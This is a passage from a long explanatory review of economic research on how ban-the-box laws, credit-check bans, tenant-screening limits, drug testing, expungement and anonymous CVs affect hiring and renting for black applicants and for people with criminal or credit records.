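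The applicants were also unusual in that half had convictions and all had names chosen to signal race. In the New Jersey birth records that Agan and Starr used, only 47 percent of black children had a distinctively black first name by their definition. Employers may therefore be less able to guess race from real applicants' names, although an address or high school can also reveal it.

### From callbacks to jobs

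Callbacks matter to applicants only if they lead to jobs. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, measured employment directly, using Current Population Survey data from 2004 to 2014. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree because this group includes many people who have recently left prison. Their difference-in-differences comparison allowed a separate employment trend for each racial group in each metropolitan area.

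After a ban-the-box law, young black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of 5.1 percent. For young Hispanic men the fall was 2.3 percentage points and only marginally significant. Employment among young white men did not change overall. The estimate for black men changed little when Doleac and Hansen compared only metropolitan areas, or only places that eventually passed a law.

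Several details fit the idea that employers were guessing. The estimated loss for black men was larger when national unemployment was high and employers could be choosier. It was 7 to 9 percent in the Northeast, Midwest and West, but 2.3 percent and not statistically significant in the South, where black men make up more of the applicants and an employer who avoided them all would struggle to fill jobs. Black men aged 35 to 64 without degrees became 2.8 percentage points more likely to work. A switch to older black men makes sense if employers were trying to avoid recent prisoners, but not if they simply disliked black people.

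Kaestner and Wang's sample from the same survey has more than twice as many black men aged 35 to 54 as aged 25 to 34. Weighting Doleac and Hansen's estimates of the loss among younger men and the gain among older men by the size of each group gives a rise of about 0.8 points in black men's employment overall. So even if both estimates are right, they show that the laws moved jobs from younger to older black men and do not show that black men as a whole lost work.

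The size of the effect on young men is hard to believe for another reason. Until 2014 most of the laws covered only government jobs, and only about 5 percent of young black men without degrees worked for state or local government. If the entire 3.4-point loss fell on those jobs, it would eliminate about two thirds of them. Doleac and Hansen argue that the effects spread beyond government jobs. Walmart, Target and Koch Industries dropped the box voluntarily, and people with records may have spent their time applying for government jobs when they could have found private ones. These effects may have occurred, but they would have had to be large to explain a 3.4-point loss.

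Burton and Wasser (2025) re-examined these results in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* and found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. Correcting the errors changed the estimates from the Current Population Survey little. Doleac and Hansen had also found smaller losses in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, but the corrections removed the evidence of an effect there. The corrected estimates from the two surveys differ by a statistically significant amount.

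Burton and Wasser tried to find out why the surveys disagree. Differences in who answers them and how statisticians weight the answers don't seem to be the reason, and there is limited evidence that the frequency of the surveys matters. The remaining candidate is sample size, which favors the larger survey, because it had a better chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in the smaller survey. Doleac and Hansen preferred the smaller survey because the larger one changed its employment questions in 2008. That is a fair concern, but they also reported losses in the larger survey when they used only data from 2008 onwards.

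Kaestner and Wang extended the analysis of the Current Population Survey to 2019. For 2004 to 2014, they found nearly the same result as Doleac and Hansen, a loss of three to four points for young black men. For 2014 to 2019, they found a gain of two to two and a half points, and for the whole period a loss of about two points. Only the 2004 to 2014 estimate was even marginally significant. They also found no consistent effect on white or Hispanic men, and the gain among older black men disappeared.

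Kaestner and Wang then separated the laws by the jobs they cover. The loss in the early years comes mainly from laws that apply only to state government employees. These laws appear to cut young black men's employment by ten percentage points, though only about 2 percent of the sample held such jobs. Unexpectedly, the effect is large in places with few state workers and absent in places with many. Kaestner and Wang think this result, and with it the loss that Doleac and Hansen found, is probably a statistical accident. They can't rule out the other explanation, that employers discriminated less after 2014 because workers had become harder to find.

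Kaestner and Wang's null result does not rule out the effect that Doleac and Hansen found. The 95 percent confidence interval for young black men over the whole period runs from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of about 0.5, which includes Doleac and Hansen's estimate. Kaestner and Wang also tested the method by estimating the laws' effect on disability, which should be zero. Ten of 45 estimates were significant, when chance would normally produce two or three. The estimates overlap, so this is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, but it suggests that this kind of comparison produces false positives too often. That is at least as much a problem for Doleac and Hansen's positive finding as for a null one.

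The evidence that ban-the-box laws reduced young black men's employment now looks weak. It depends on one survey and one period, and the larger survey doesn't confirm the reduction.

### Did people with records find work?

Household surveys such as the Current Population Survey don't record convictions, so they can't show whether the laws helped people with criminal records. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger (2021) instead compared neighbourhoods that had high rates of violent crime in 2000, where more residents presumably have records, with low-crime neighbourhoods in the same cities. After a ban-the-box law, employment among residents of the high-crime neighbourhoods rose by about 3.5 percent relative to the low-crime ones. In a separate analysis of the American Community Survey, they found that black men's employment increased.

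Doleac and Hansen object that different people may have moved into these neighbourhoods over the years, and that the analysis doesn't control for this. Kaestner and Wang point out that even in a high-crime neighbourhood only a tiny fraction of residents have records. To raise total employment there by 3.5 percent, the laws would have had to improve that small group's job prospects enormously. Doleac and Hansen's result faces the same sort of objection, that the effect is too big for the number of people the laws could plausibly have reached.

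Three other studies, all of which Kaestner and Wang review, follow people known to have records. Terry-Ann Craigie (2020) found that young adults with convictions became about four percentage points more likely to hold a public-sector job where a ban-the-box law applied, an increase of roughly 60 percent. Their chances of other kinds of work didn't fall. Rose (2020) studied people in Seattle who had been in prison or under supervision by the corrections department, and found that the city's law, which also covers private employers, had no meaningful effect on their employment. Osborne Jackson and Bo Zhao (2017) found that employment fell by two to three points among people with records in Massachusetts. But employment in their comparison groups seems to have been moving differently before the reform, so that result is hard to trust.

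Craigie's result is the most encouraging, and it makes sense that the clearest gain would be in government hiring, where most of the early laws applied. NCSL's *Ban the Box Policy Snapshot*, a summary for state legislators, reports that hires of people with records in Washington, D.C., rose by a third after the city's law, to 21 percent of new hires. This figure has no comparison group, so the increase may partly reflect changes in who applied or how many people were hired.

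### Are employers or the laws to blame?

NELP accepts that employers without access to records often use skin colour as a proxy for criminality, and that young black men suffer most from this. But it objects to blaming the laws. Employers discriminated long before the box was banned. In an experiment by the sociologist Devah Pager, white applicants with a record received more callbacks than black applicants without one. Guessing from race is also illegal whether or not an application includes the box, so NELP wants governments to keep the bans, enforce Title VII, and seal old and minor records.

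NELP also argues that accurate guesses would not excuse discrimination. US law forbids health insurers to charge women and men different premiums, even though they use health care differently. An employer who worries that a young woman will become pregnant may not reject her for that reason. On this view, a society can decide that people with criminal records deserve a second chance and that nobody should lose a job because of an average for their race, and it should not have to give up either principle because some employers break the law.

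Agan and Starr agree that the guessing is illegal, but reply that legislators have to choose policies for the employers they have, and that laws against hiring discrimination are notoriously hard to enforce. An applicant like Washington never learns how the manager treated Weber. Nearly nine in ten applications in the experiment led to no callback, so silence from one employer is hardly evidence of discrimination. Moreover, the employers who removed the box had treated black and white applicants almost equally while they could still see records, so the law changed their behaviour, even though they are responsible for what they did afterwards.

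In their Cato Institute summary, Agan and Starr conclude that the laws are counterproductive as a way to reduce racial disparities, at least on their own. They suggest combining them with better enforcement or with larger tax credits for employers who hire people with records. They accept that legislators might reasonably keep the laws to help people of any race who have records. Doleac and Hansen are more critical. As Kreuze reports in a summary of their work, they argue that policymakers can't wish away employers' worries and would do better to address them, by giving employers *more* information about applicants with records or by helping those applicants prepare for work.

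NELP makes the stronger argument about blame. But its case for keeping the laws depends on enforcement that mostly doesn't exist yet, and on gains for people with criminal records that have so far been clear only in public-sector jobs. The economists' case against the laws relies on job losses that later research has not confirmed.

### How can callbacks change if employment doesn't?

The experiment and the null results on employment could both be right. The simplest reason is that most employers had no box to remove. Agan and Starr's arithmetic implies that the black callback rate fell by 1.7 points at employers that did remove it, but these employers received only about a third of the applications in the experiment. Averaged over all applications, the fall is a little under 0.6 points, from a black callback rate of about 10 percent. If hires fell in the same proportion and workers left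 their jobs at the same rate as before, a group's employment rate would eventually fall from 70 percent to a little under 69 percent. Kaestner and Wang's estimates for young black men have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so they would probably miss an effect of this size. This example also assumes a law that covers private employers, which most laws before 2014 didn't.

Poor compliance would shrink the effect further. Large chains mostly obeyed. In Agan and Starr's experiment, the share of applications with a box fell from 37 to 4 percent. Other employers may be less careful. A 2016 survey of businesses in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area found that 21 percent still had the question on their forms, in breach of the law, and another 23 percent had replaced it with a notice about background checks. Employers can also secretly look applicants up online. None of the employment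 studies compares places where employers obey the law with places where they don't.

Later background checks could undo some of the changes in callbacks. A white man with a conviction who now gets an interview may still lose the job when the employer sees his record. The law has then wasted some of his and the employer's time, and the job may go to someone the employer would have hired anyway. The experiment stopped at the first reply, so it can't show how often this happens. Doleac and Hansen have indirect evidence that some of the gains for white men last. Where the law also covered private employers or government contractors, young white men's employment rose by 3.7 percentage points. But few places had such laws by 2014, and in Kaestner and Wang's data for 2014 to 2019, the estimate for laws covering private employers is under half a percentage point and not statistically significant.

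Applicants can also look elsewhere. A black man without a record who hears nothing from one restaurant may find work through a friend, or at another restaurant that never asked about records. Doleac and Hansen suggest that personal networks explain why the employment loss they estimated for Hispanic men disappeared after about three years. For black men, the loss grew from under three percentage points in the first year to about eight from the fourth year on, although the later figures come only from places that adopted a law early. These studies have no data on where people applied, so the role of job search is a guess.

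The role of the labour market has been tested more directly, with mixed results. Doleac and Hansen found that the losses grew with national unemployment, and in Kaestner and Wang's data the effect changed sign after 2014. Both findings fit the idea that employers stop guessing when they are short of workers. But unemployment was high in the years around the 2008 financial crisis, when much else was changing too. Kaestner and Wang's breakdown by type of law also suggests that the early losses were never real.

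## What happened when other records were hidden, or revealed?

Bans on credit checks seem to have helped people with money troubles find work, but to have made finding work harder for black job seekers as a group. After Minneapolis restricted tenant screening, the city's landlords became less likely to reply favourably to people with African American or Somali names. Giving employers more information has mostly helped applicants whom employers wrongly suspect. It helps people with bad records only if they also have something good to show, or if someone else covers the employer's risk.

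### Bans on credit checks

A credit report lists a person's debts, missed payments and bankruptcies. In a 2010 survey, about 60 percent of US employers checked the reports of at least some applicants. Critics objected that a missed payment reveals little about how well someone works. Washington State passed the first law against the practice in 2007, and by 2021 eleven states had one. These laws forbid credit checks, whereas ban-the-box laws mostly postpone criminal record checks. But the credit check laws exempt many jobs, typically those in finance or management and those where a worker could easily steal or commit fraud. Demos, a think tank, found no successful enforcement action under any of these laws.

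Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans on pre-employment credit checks lowered the job-finding rate of black job seekers by 3 percentage points. The bans also raised the involuntary job-loss rate of newly hired black workers by 4 points. Black Americans have lower credit scores on average than white Americans, which was a reason to expect the bans to help them.

Bartik and Nelson's explanation is that employers learned more about black applicants from credit reports than from the remaining signals. They estimate that the errors in interviews and other screening tools have a standard deviation about 60 percent higher for black applicants than for white ones. In the earlier numerical example, the interview was the only signal and got 50 percent of the weight. With errors 60 percent larger, it would get only 28 percent, and the group average would get the rest.

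The rise in job losses supports this account. If employers had simply become more reluctant to hire black applicants, they would have hired only the strongest and had less reason to dismiss them later. An employer who loses a useful signal both turns away good workers and hires others who don't last.

Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening* reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, which estimated that black job-finding fell by roughly 7 to 15 percent and had less conclusive results for Hispanic and white job seekers. That version used the Current Population Survey, the source of the disputed ban-the-box results, so the same worry about chance findings applies. But a chance finding is less likely here because the earlier version also used state unemployment insurance records and compared jobs that the bans covered with jobs they exempted.

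None of this shows what happened to people with bad credit, whom the laws were meant to help. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) looked for them in a government survey that followed about 42,000 households from 2008 to 2013. The survey asked whether, at any time in the past year, the household had not met all its essential expenses. Among the unemployed, 27 percent said yes. That answer is a fairly good proxy for bad credit. In a separate survey, 57 percent of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills reported subprime credit scores, compared with 19 percent of everyone else.

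After a ban, the rate at which these distressed job seekers found work rose 28 percent relative to that of distressed job seekers in states without one. Friedberg and colleagues calculate that this shortened the average wait for a job, which was 26 weeks, by about seven weeks. The reduction is closer to six weeks if the chance of finding work is the same every week. The improvement appeared only after the bans took effect, and only among people whose work history pointed to jobs that the bans covered. Those who found work also kept it longer than distressed new hires elsewhere, so there is no sign that employers regretted hiring them.

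For people without money troubles, the estimated change was small and not statistically significant. But among the unemployed, they outnumber people with money troubles by about five to two. If both groups found work at similar rates before the bans, an 11 percent fall in the larger group's job-finding rate would cancel the smaller group's whole gain. Friedberg and colleagues can't rule out an offsetting fall, and they found no significant change in overall employment, so the bans may have changed who got jobs without changing the number of jobs.

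The survey includes too few black job seekers in the states with bans to test Bartik and Nelson's result directly. When Friedberg and colleagues applied the Current Population Survey's definitions and sample restrictions to their own data, their estimate became more negative and moved closer to Bartik and Nelson's. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in who each survey counts as a job seeker.

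*No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) compared neighbourhoods instead of people. Where the average credit score was below 620, employment among residents rose by roughly 1.9 to 3.3 percent after a ban on employer credit checks. A gain of this size is believable because the average resident had poor credit, whereas the similar neighbourhood study of ban-the-box laws was open to the objection that few residents have criminal records. The largest gains were in better-paid jobs and in government, while fewer residents worked in construction and food service. Employment in finance, which the bans usually exempt, did not change.

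In neighbourhoods with average scores between 630 and 650, however, employment fell relative to other places. People there have mediocre credit, and many probably expected to benefit. Clifford and Shoag attribute the loss to employers asking for other qualifications instead. In 74 million online job advertisements from 2007 to 2014, they found that a larger share of jobs in low-score areas required a college degree or previous experience after a ban. An applicant with passable credit and no degree could pass a credit check but not meet the new requirements. People under 22, who have had little time to get either a degree or experience, also did relatively worse. Unemployment among black people of prime working age rose by 1 percentage point relative to white people.

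This kind of substitution is harder to police than guessing from a name. An employer who requires a degree applies the same rule to every applicant and may never think about race. Better enforcement against racial guessing, which NELP recommends for ban-the-box laws, would leave the degree requirement in place.

Some employers may also have tried to hire fewer workers. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2019), by Kristle Cortés, Andrew Glover and Murat Tasci, found that vacancies fell in the occupations the bans covered, relative to exempt ones. This fits the case in the hiring example where an employer with high standards can't tell applicants apart and calls nobody.

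The gains for distressed job seekers and the losses for black job seekers can both be real, even though distressed job seekers were more likely than others to be black. A black applicant with a bankruptcy may well have gained from a ban. Theory suggests that the losses fell on black applicants with good credit, who could no longer show it to employers.

### Tenant screening in Minneapolis

Landlords face a similar problem to employers, though many care more about whether a tenant meets a minimum standard than about finding the best one available. In June 2020 Minneapolis barred landlords with more than 15 units from considering evictions and misdemeanours over three years old and most felonies over seven years old. These landlords could no longer use a credit score as a cutoff or require an income of three times the rent. They could still run a background check and read a credit report, and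 neither the applicant nor the city can easily tell how a landlord uses the results.

Gorzig and Rho (2025), in *The impact of renter protection policies on rental housing discrimination*, tested how landlords responded. From January 2020 to February 2021, they emailed landlords who had advertised on Craigslist in Minneapolis and in neighbouring St. Paul, where a nearly identical law took effect in March 2021. They signed the emails with white names such as Lucas Peterson, African American names such as Andre Robinson, or Somali names such as Khalid Bahdoon. They used high-status African American names and low-status white ones to narrow the difference in perceived class, because people in a pretest associated even the higher-status African American names with lower social class than the lower-status white ones.

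McKay and Leo (2023) report in *Unintended consequences of limiting rental screening*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that the study covered more than 6,700 listings. But the estimates of the law's effect use only 1,429 emails to companies that probably had at least 15 units, because the law did not apply to smaller landlords until later. Gorzig and Rho sent just 485 of those emails after the law took effect. Landlords gave a positive answer, usually an offer to show the property, to 42 percent of the 1,429 emails.

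The table gives differences in the rate of positive answers, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Compared with white names | African American names | Somali names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minneapolis before the law | +4.8 | −3.3 |
| Minneapolis after the law | −12.5 | −19.1 |
| Change | −17.3 (−33.4 to −1.2) | −15.8 (−31.5 to −0.1) |
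| Change relative to St. Paul | −30.8 (−56.7 to −4.9) | −35.0 (−61.1 to −8.9) |

Neither gap before the law was statistically significant. The changes are large but very uncertain, and the Minneapolis figures fit anything from almost no effect to a drop of over 30 points.

The emails never mentioned a record, before or after the law, so the landlords did not lose any information about these people. The law changed how they could screen applicants later, and which people their advertisements had already discouraged from replying. A landlord who writes "no felonies" in an advertisement can assume that most people who reply have none. Among Minneapolis advertisements for homes with two or more bedrooms, the share that ruled out people with criminal records fell from 10.6 to 4.5 percent after the law, and the share that stated a credit score cutoff from 8.9 to 2.3 percent. Advertisements for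 smaller flats had rarely included such terms.

The change in replies follows the same pattern. Both groups lost about 24 points relative to white names for the larger homes, and about 8 points, which was not statistically significant, for one-bedroom flats and studios. Men lost more than women. In neighbourhoods with above-average crime, African American names lost 36 points and Somali names lost 29, compared with 4 and 7 points elsewhere. This is what we would expect if landlords were guessing about criminal records. But the samples are small, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could easily explain the differences between men and women and between large and small homes. The difference between high-crime and low-crime neighbourhoods is less likely to be due to chance, at least for African American names.

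The comparison with St. Paul roughly doubles the estimates because positive replies to white names fell there by about 19 points, while replies to the other names fell much less. Gorzig and Rho suggest that St. Paul landlords wanted to counteract racial inequality after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. But the murder happened in Minneapolis, and it is hard to see why landlords there would have reacted less. If the fall in St. Paul was partly due to chance in a small sample, the Minneapolis figures are the better guide to the size of the effect.

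Floyd's murder also came only a week before the law took effect. Gorzig and Rho repeated the analysis without the two zip codes where protests did the most property damage, and still found losses of 15 to 16 points, though these were significant only at the 10 percent level. This check does not account for any change in attitudes across the whole city.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because Minnesota suspended most evictions from March 2020. A tenant who stopped paying could then cost a landlord far more than usual. Arefeva, Jowers and colleagues sent landlords more than 25,000 inquiries for *Discrimination During Eviction Moratoria* (2024) and found that discrimination intensified under such suspensions. Minnesota's suspension applied in both cities, so it can't by itself explain why they diverged. But Gorzig and Rho acknowledge that it may have magnified the law's effect.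 If it did, a similar law might do less harm in ordinary times.

The law probably made Minneapolis landlords less willing to answer black applicants, but this experiment can't measure precisely how much less. It also can't show whether real renters with old convictions or evictions found homes more easily, because none of the fictitious renters revealed such a record.

### What drug tests did for black workers

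Employers began testing workers and applicants for drugs on a large scale in the 1980s. Among workplaces with at least 50 employees, the share that tested rose from 16 percent in 1988 to 48 percent in 1993. Wozniak (2014), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, found that black workers gained from testing, although many people had assumed they would suffer.

The study compares states with different laws on testing. Fourteen states encouraged testing, for example by offering rebates on insurance that employers must buy or by limiting employers' legal liability, and seven restricted it. After a state passed a law encouraging tests, the share of low-skilled black men working in industries where testing is common rose by 7 to 10 percent relative to all states without such a law, and by up to 30 percent relative to states that restricted testing. These men's wages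 rose by 3 to 4 percent on the first comparison and 12 percent on the second, because they moved into larger firms and better-paying industries.

In national surveys from 1990 to 2006, 12 percent of black respondents and 13 percent of white ones reported using a drug in the past month. Among people without a college education, the figure was 19 percent for both groups. But there is good evidence that Americans, including police officers, believed black people used drugs much more. A negative test let a black applicant disprove that belief about himself. Employers may instead have known the true averages but found individual black applicants harder to judge, as Bartik and Nelson argue about interviews. Wozniak can't separate the two explanations.

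The size of the gains is uncertain. Wozniak could not observe which employers tested, and there is little direct evidence that the laws changed how many did. Reported testing grew in Louisiana after it passed a law encouraging tests, while it declined somewhat in states that had started from similar levels. The evidence on laws that restrict testing is mixed. The largest effects were also on which industries black men worked in, and moving between industries doesn't reduce unemployment. Some of the gains may also have been losses for white women, whom employers in the restrictive states seem to have hired in place of black workers.

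Other kinds of information have had weaker effects. Wozniak describes a study by David Autor and David Scarborough of a skills test for low-paid service jobs. Minority applicants scored lower, and many people feared that the test would shut them out, but the employer got more productive workers and the racial mix of its hires stayed the same. On criminal records, Clifford and Shoag cite a study by Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll in which employers who ran checks were more likely to hire black workers. They also cite Keith Finlay's finding that wider checking did not improve the prospects of people who had no record but belonged to groups with high incarceration rates. These people should have benefited most, so the general case for opening records is weaker than the drug-test results alone suggest.

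### Insurance, reviews and shorter background checks

Drug testing helps people who pass the test. In *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2022) looked for ways to help people with a criminal record. They worked with a large US staffing platform where businesses post short-term, mostly entry-level jobs. The platform offers each job to every qualified worker, and the first to accept gets it. Before the study, the platform's background check had screened out up to 30 percent of potential applicants.

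In spring 2020 the platform asked 1,095 hiring managers at 913 businesses whether they would let people with criminal records take their jobs under various terms, which it assigned at random. The managers had reason to answer honestly because the platform told them their choices could determine who was able to accept their jobs in future. The table shows the share of businesses that agreed.

| What the platform offered | Businesses that agreed |
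| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 39% |
| Only workers with one well-reviewed job on the platform | 50% |
| Insurance against theft or harm, up to $5,000 | 51% |
| The worker's entire wage | 54% |
| Only workers with no arrest or conviction in the past year | 60% |

With no offer, 68 percent of businesses would accept workers with records if a job was hard to fill. This fits the idea that employers are less choosy when workers are scarce.

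The insurance result suggests that many businesses have an exaggerated fear of these workers, or a strong dislike of risk. By the experiment's estimates, $5,000 of cover raised demand about as much as an 80 percent wage subsidy. At the platform's typical pay of $15 an hour, a business that weighed only average costs would value the two equally only if a worker with a record caused a $5,000 loss about once every fifty working days. Raising the cover to $5 million made no statistically significant difference, so businesses seem to worry more about petty theft than about rare disasters.

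Some managers also learned how workers with records had performed. A few of these workers had completed a first job before their background check came back, and Cullen and colleagues compared their ratings with everyone else's. The workers with records earned five stars on 87 percent of jobs, and the others on 86 percent. Managers had expected a lower figure for workers with records, and learning the true one raised the share willing to accept them by about 6 percentage points. Telling managers that these workers also had fewer no-shows and fewer bad ratings corrected the managers' beliefs but did not significantly change their decisions.

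The most successful offer in the table was a criminal record check limited to the past year. It raised willingness by 21 points, even though it hides older convictions, because it excluded the people who worried managers most. It doesn't help anyone with a recent arrest, even one that never led to a conviction. The type of offence also mattered: only 6 percent of businesses would accept someone with a violent felony conviction, while 51 percent would accept someone with a drug misdemeanour. Neither a box on an application form nor a guess based on a name distinguishes between those two people.

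These results come from short-term jobs, where a bad choice does little harm and managers don't meet workers beforehand. Only about 14 percent of the managers the platform contacted finished the questions, and they came from businesses that used the platform unusually often. The ratings cover first jobs only. Still, the platform acted on the answers, and by August 2021 it had opened more than 12,000 jobs to people with records.

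The experiment is relevant to the ban-the-box dispute, although it did not measure racial discrimination. An employer who is willing to hire people with criminal records has no reason to use applicants' names to guess who has one. Insurance and better information could therefore weaken the motive for guessing by race, while a ban leaves that motive in place.

### Erasing the records of selected people

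Expungement erases the criminal records of selected people, such as those with a single old and minor conviction, whereas a ban-the-box law stops employers from asking any applicant about a record. This difference matters in the hiring example, where hiding all 30 records among group B's 100 applicants left the group's average value at 88, just below the employer's minimum of 90, so none of them got a call.

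Suppose instead that the state erases five of the 30 records. The employer now sees 75 B applicants with clean records. Seventy are worth 100 and five are worth 60, for an average of 97.3, so it calls them all. Five people with convictions gain callbacks and nobody loses one. The state could erase up to 23 of the 30 records without the average falling below 90. If the state chooses people who have stayed out of trouble and now work as well as anyone else, the employer loses nothing. The people whose records remain visible are no better off.

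The evidence on actual expungements is encouraging but limited. Gorzig and Rho cite a 2020 study in which J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr, co-author of the ban-the-box experiment, found that expungement improved employment for people with records, especially black people. Such research is difficult partly because people who get a record erased may already have been doing better than others with similar convictions.

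Credit bureaus provide a cleaner test, because they remove bad marks on a fixed schedule. In the United States, a bankruptcy disappears from a credit report after seven to ten years. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (2020), by Will Dobbie, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Neale Mahoney and Jae Song, linked bankruptcy records to tax data. When the mark disappeared, people's credit scores jumped and they borrowed more, but their employment and earnings did not change, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but small effects. But in Sweden, where notices of default disappeared after three years, a study of pawnshop borrowers found gains in employment. Friedberg and colleagues estimate that these gains were about as large as those from the US bans.

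The age of the records may explain the difference, since employers probably care less about a bankruptcy from a decade ago than about a default from three years ago. Friedberg and colleagues also point out that a ban hides all of someone's missed payments and court judgments, while removing one mark leaves the others visible. Applicants with a felony conviction received many fewer callbacks in Agan and Starr's experiment, so erasing a conviction should matter more than erasing an old bankruptcy.

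### Has revealing worked better than hiding?

Revealing information has probably been better than hiding it for black applicants with nothing damaging in their records. They seem to have lost callbacks under ban-the-box laws and jobs under credit-check bans, and they gained from drug tests. One likely reason for this pattern is that employers held false beliefs about drug use and criminal records. The main exception is Finlay's finding on criminal record checks.

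People with a bankruptcy, a conviction or a drug habit are less likely to benefit from open records. An open credit file doesn't help someone who has missed payments, and the best evidence of gains for such people comes from bans on credit checks, which hid the file. A policy that hides or reveals everyone's records will therefore tend to help either people with clean records or people with bad ones, at the other group's expense.

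Effect sizes are also hard to compare across the two kinds of evidence. The studies of credit-check bans measured whether people actually found work, while Cullen and colleagues measured what managers would accept, and Wozniak mainly measured which industries black men worked in. Providing extra information also burdens applicants, since every honest one must take the drug test to be believed.

Insurance avoids part of this conflict because it lowers the cost of hiring the wrong person without revealing or hiding information. The US government offers it through the Federal Bonding Program, which covers $5,000, the same amount that worked in the staffing experiment. But the program issued only 1,691 policies in the latest year that Cullen and colleagues report. They suspect that many employers have never heard of the program or find it too hard to use.

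## Do candidates gain when their names are hidden?

Hiding names tends to help minority candidates if recruiters would otherwise mark them down, and to hurt them if recruiters would have made allowances for them. Minority candidates' chances of an interview improved in trials in Gothenburg, The Hague and Helsinki, but fell by more than half in France. Screens at orchestra auditions may help women, though the evidence is much weaker than is widely believed. Software that hides race from prosecutors has so far made little measurable difference to whom they charge.

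Unlike a ban-the-box law, an anonymous application hides a candidate's group but leaves the qualifications visible, so in theory it should have a different effect. A recruiter who dislikes a minority can't act on that, at least until the interview, and one who guesses from group averages has to use the same average for everyone. In the earlier example, an employer relying on an interview alone predicted a skill of 55 for one worker and 50 for an equally skilled worker from a lower-average group. If the groups are equally large and the employer can't tell them apart, it predicts about 53 for both, so the worker from the lower-average group gains and the other loses.

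This prediction can fail if the recruiter had been favouring minority candidates, or if a candidate's background changes what the rest of the CV means. Both seem to have happened in France.

### The French trial

In 2006 France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the decree needed to enforce it. Instead, the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, ran a trial from November 2009 to November 2010, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2011) evaluated in *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme*. Pôle Emploi invited firms of that size to take part if they were filling jobs lasting more than three months. About 62 percent, or roughly 1,000 firms, agreed.

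Pôle Emploi staff picked suitable candidates for each job, and firms were then randomly assigned to receive either ordinary or anonymous CVs. The anonymous CVs left out the candidate's name, address, age, sex, nationality, photograph and family situation. Staff arranged the interviews for these candidates, so the firm learned who they were only when it met them.

The table shows the share of candidates whom firms interviewed. The minority candidates came from immigrant families, lived in deprived urban areas, or both.

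| CV | Minority candidates | Other candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With name | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| Anonymous | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 |

J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* gives later calculations, in which the gap in interview rates between minority candidates and others was 2.4 percentage points with names and 13 points without them. The gap in hiring rates widened by 3.7 points when names were hidden. Firms held about as many interviews and made about as many job offers with either kind of CV, so anonymity mostly moved interviews from minority candidates to others. It didn't appear to give firms better workers, since they kept a similar share of new hires after the trial period and were equally satisfied with the recruitment.

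For women, the effect depended on the recruiter's sex. With names on the CVs, male recruiters interviewed one woman in 27 and one man in 5. With anonymous CVs, they interviewed one woman in 6 and one man in 13. They hired one woman in 167 and one man in 34 with names, and one woman in 17 and one man in 59 without. Female recruiters favoured women when they could see names, though less strongly than male recruiters favoured men, so the effects of anonymity cancelled out and women as a whole gained nothing.

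The exact odds for women are not very reliable, because the study had outcomes for only 1,268 candidates, and dividing them by their own sex and the recruiter's leaves about 300 in each group. Still, the women's gain lasted beyond the interview, where the recruiter could see who they were. This is some evidence against the common objection that anonymity only postpones discrimination.

### Why did anonymity hurt minority candidates?

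When CVs were anonymous, recruiters interviewed minority candidates far less often than others, so what remained on the minority candidates' CVs must have looked weaker. The gap nearly disappeared when the CVs showed names and addresses. Minority candidates at these firms must therefore have benefited when recruiters knew they belonged to a minority.

One explanation, which the evidence supports, is that the firms that volunteered were unusually well disposed to minorities. When volunteers and firms that had declined both received ordinary CVs, the volunteers were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates, although the two groups looked similar in most other ways. In their 2011 report, Behaghel and colleagues doubted that this could be the whole explanation, because not all the volunteers had an exemplary record on discrimination.

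The other explanation is that recruiters used names and addresses to interpret the rest of the CV. A year out of work may suggest a weak candidate, but less so if the candidate lives where even good workers struggle to find jobs. The volunteers did give less weight to interrupted careers and other bad signs when the candidate came from a minority. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) give both explanations in the published article, *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*.

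An invented example shows how the second explanation can work without any favouritism. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half the candidates in each would do the job well. Among majority candidates, 20 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the weak ones have a gap in their work history. Minority candidates find it harder to get work, so 50 percent of the good ones have a gap, as do 60 percent of the weak ones. A recruiter who knows the group estimates that a candidate with a gap has a 25 percent chance of being good if they are from the majority, and about 45 percent if they are from the minority.

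If the recruiter sees names and interviews anyone with at least a 40 percent chance of being good, every minority candidate gets an interview, as do the 60 percent of majority candidates without a gap. Without names, any candidate with a gap has a 37 percent chance of being good, so the recruiter rejects them all, and the share of minority candidates who get an interview falls from 100 to 45 percent. Whether hiding names helps or hurts minority candidates depends on how selective the job is. With a bar of 60 percent, hiding names raises the share of minority candidates who get an interview from zero to the 45 percent without a gap.

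The two explanations overlap, since a sympathetic recruiter is probably also more likely to excuse a gap, but they imply different effects for a compulsory law. If the result came from the kind of firm that volunteered, a law would also reach firms that discriminate, where minority candidates should gain. J-PAL's *Modifier les CV pour lutter contre la discrimination à l'embauche* (2019) reports that 27 of 31 comparisons from experiments with fictitious CVs in 13 countries found discrimination. But if ordinary firms also excuse gaps for minority candidates, some of the harm would remain. The French trial can't settle this because only volunteers took part in the random draw. The government abandoned the policy in 2015.

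### Trials in other countries

Most other trials have had better results. Rinne (2025), an economist who worked on the German trial, reviews them in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*. In most of them, minority and majority candidates with comparable qualifications had similar chances of an interview once their applications were anonymous.

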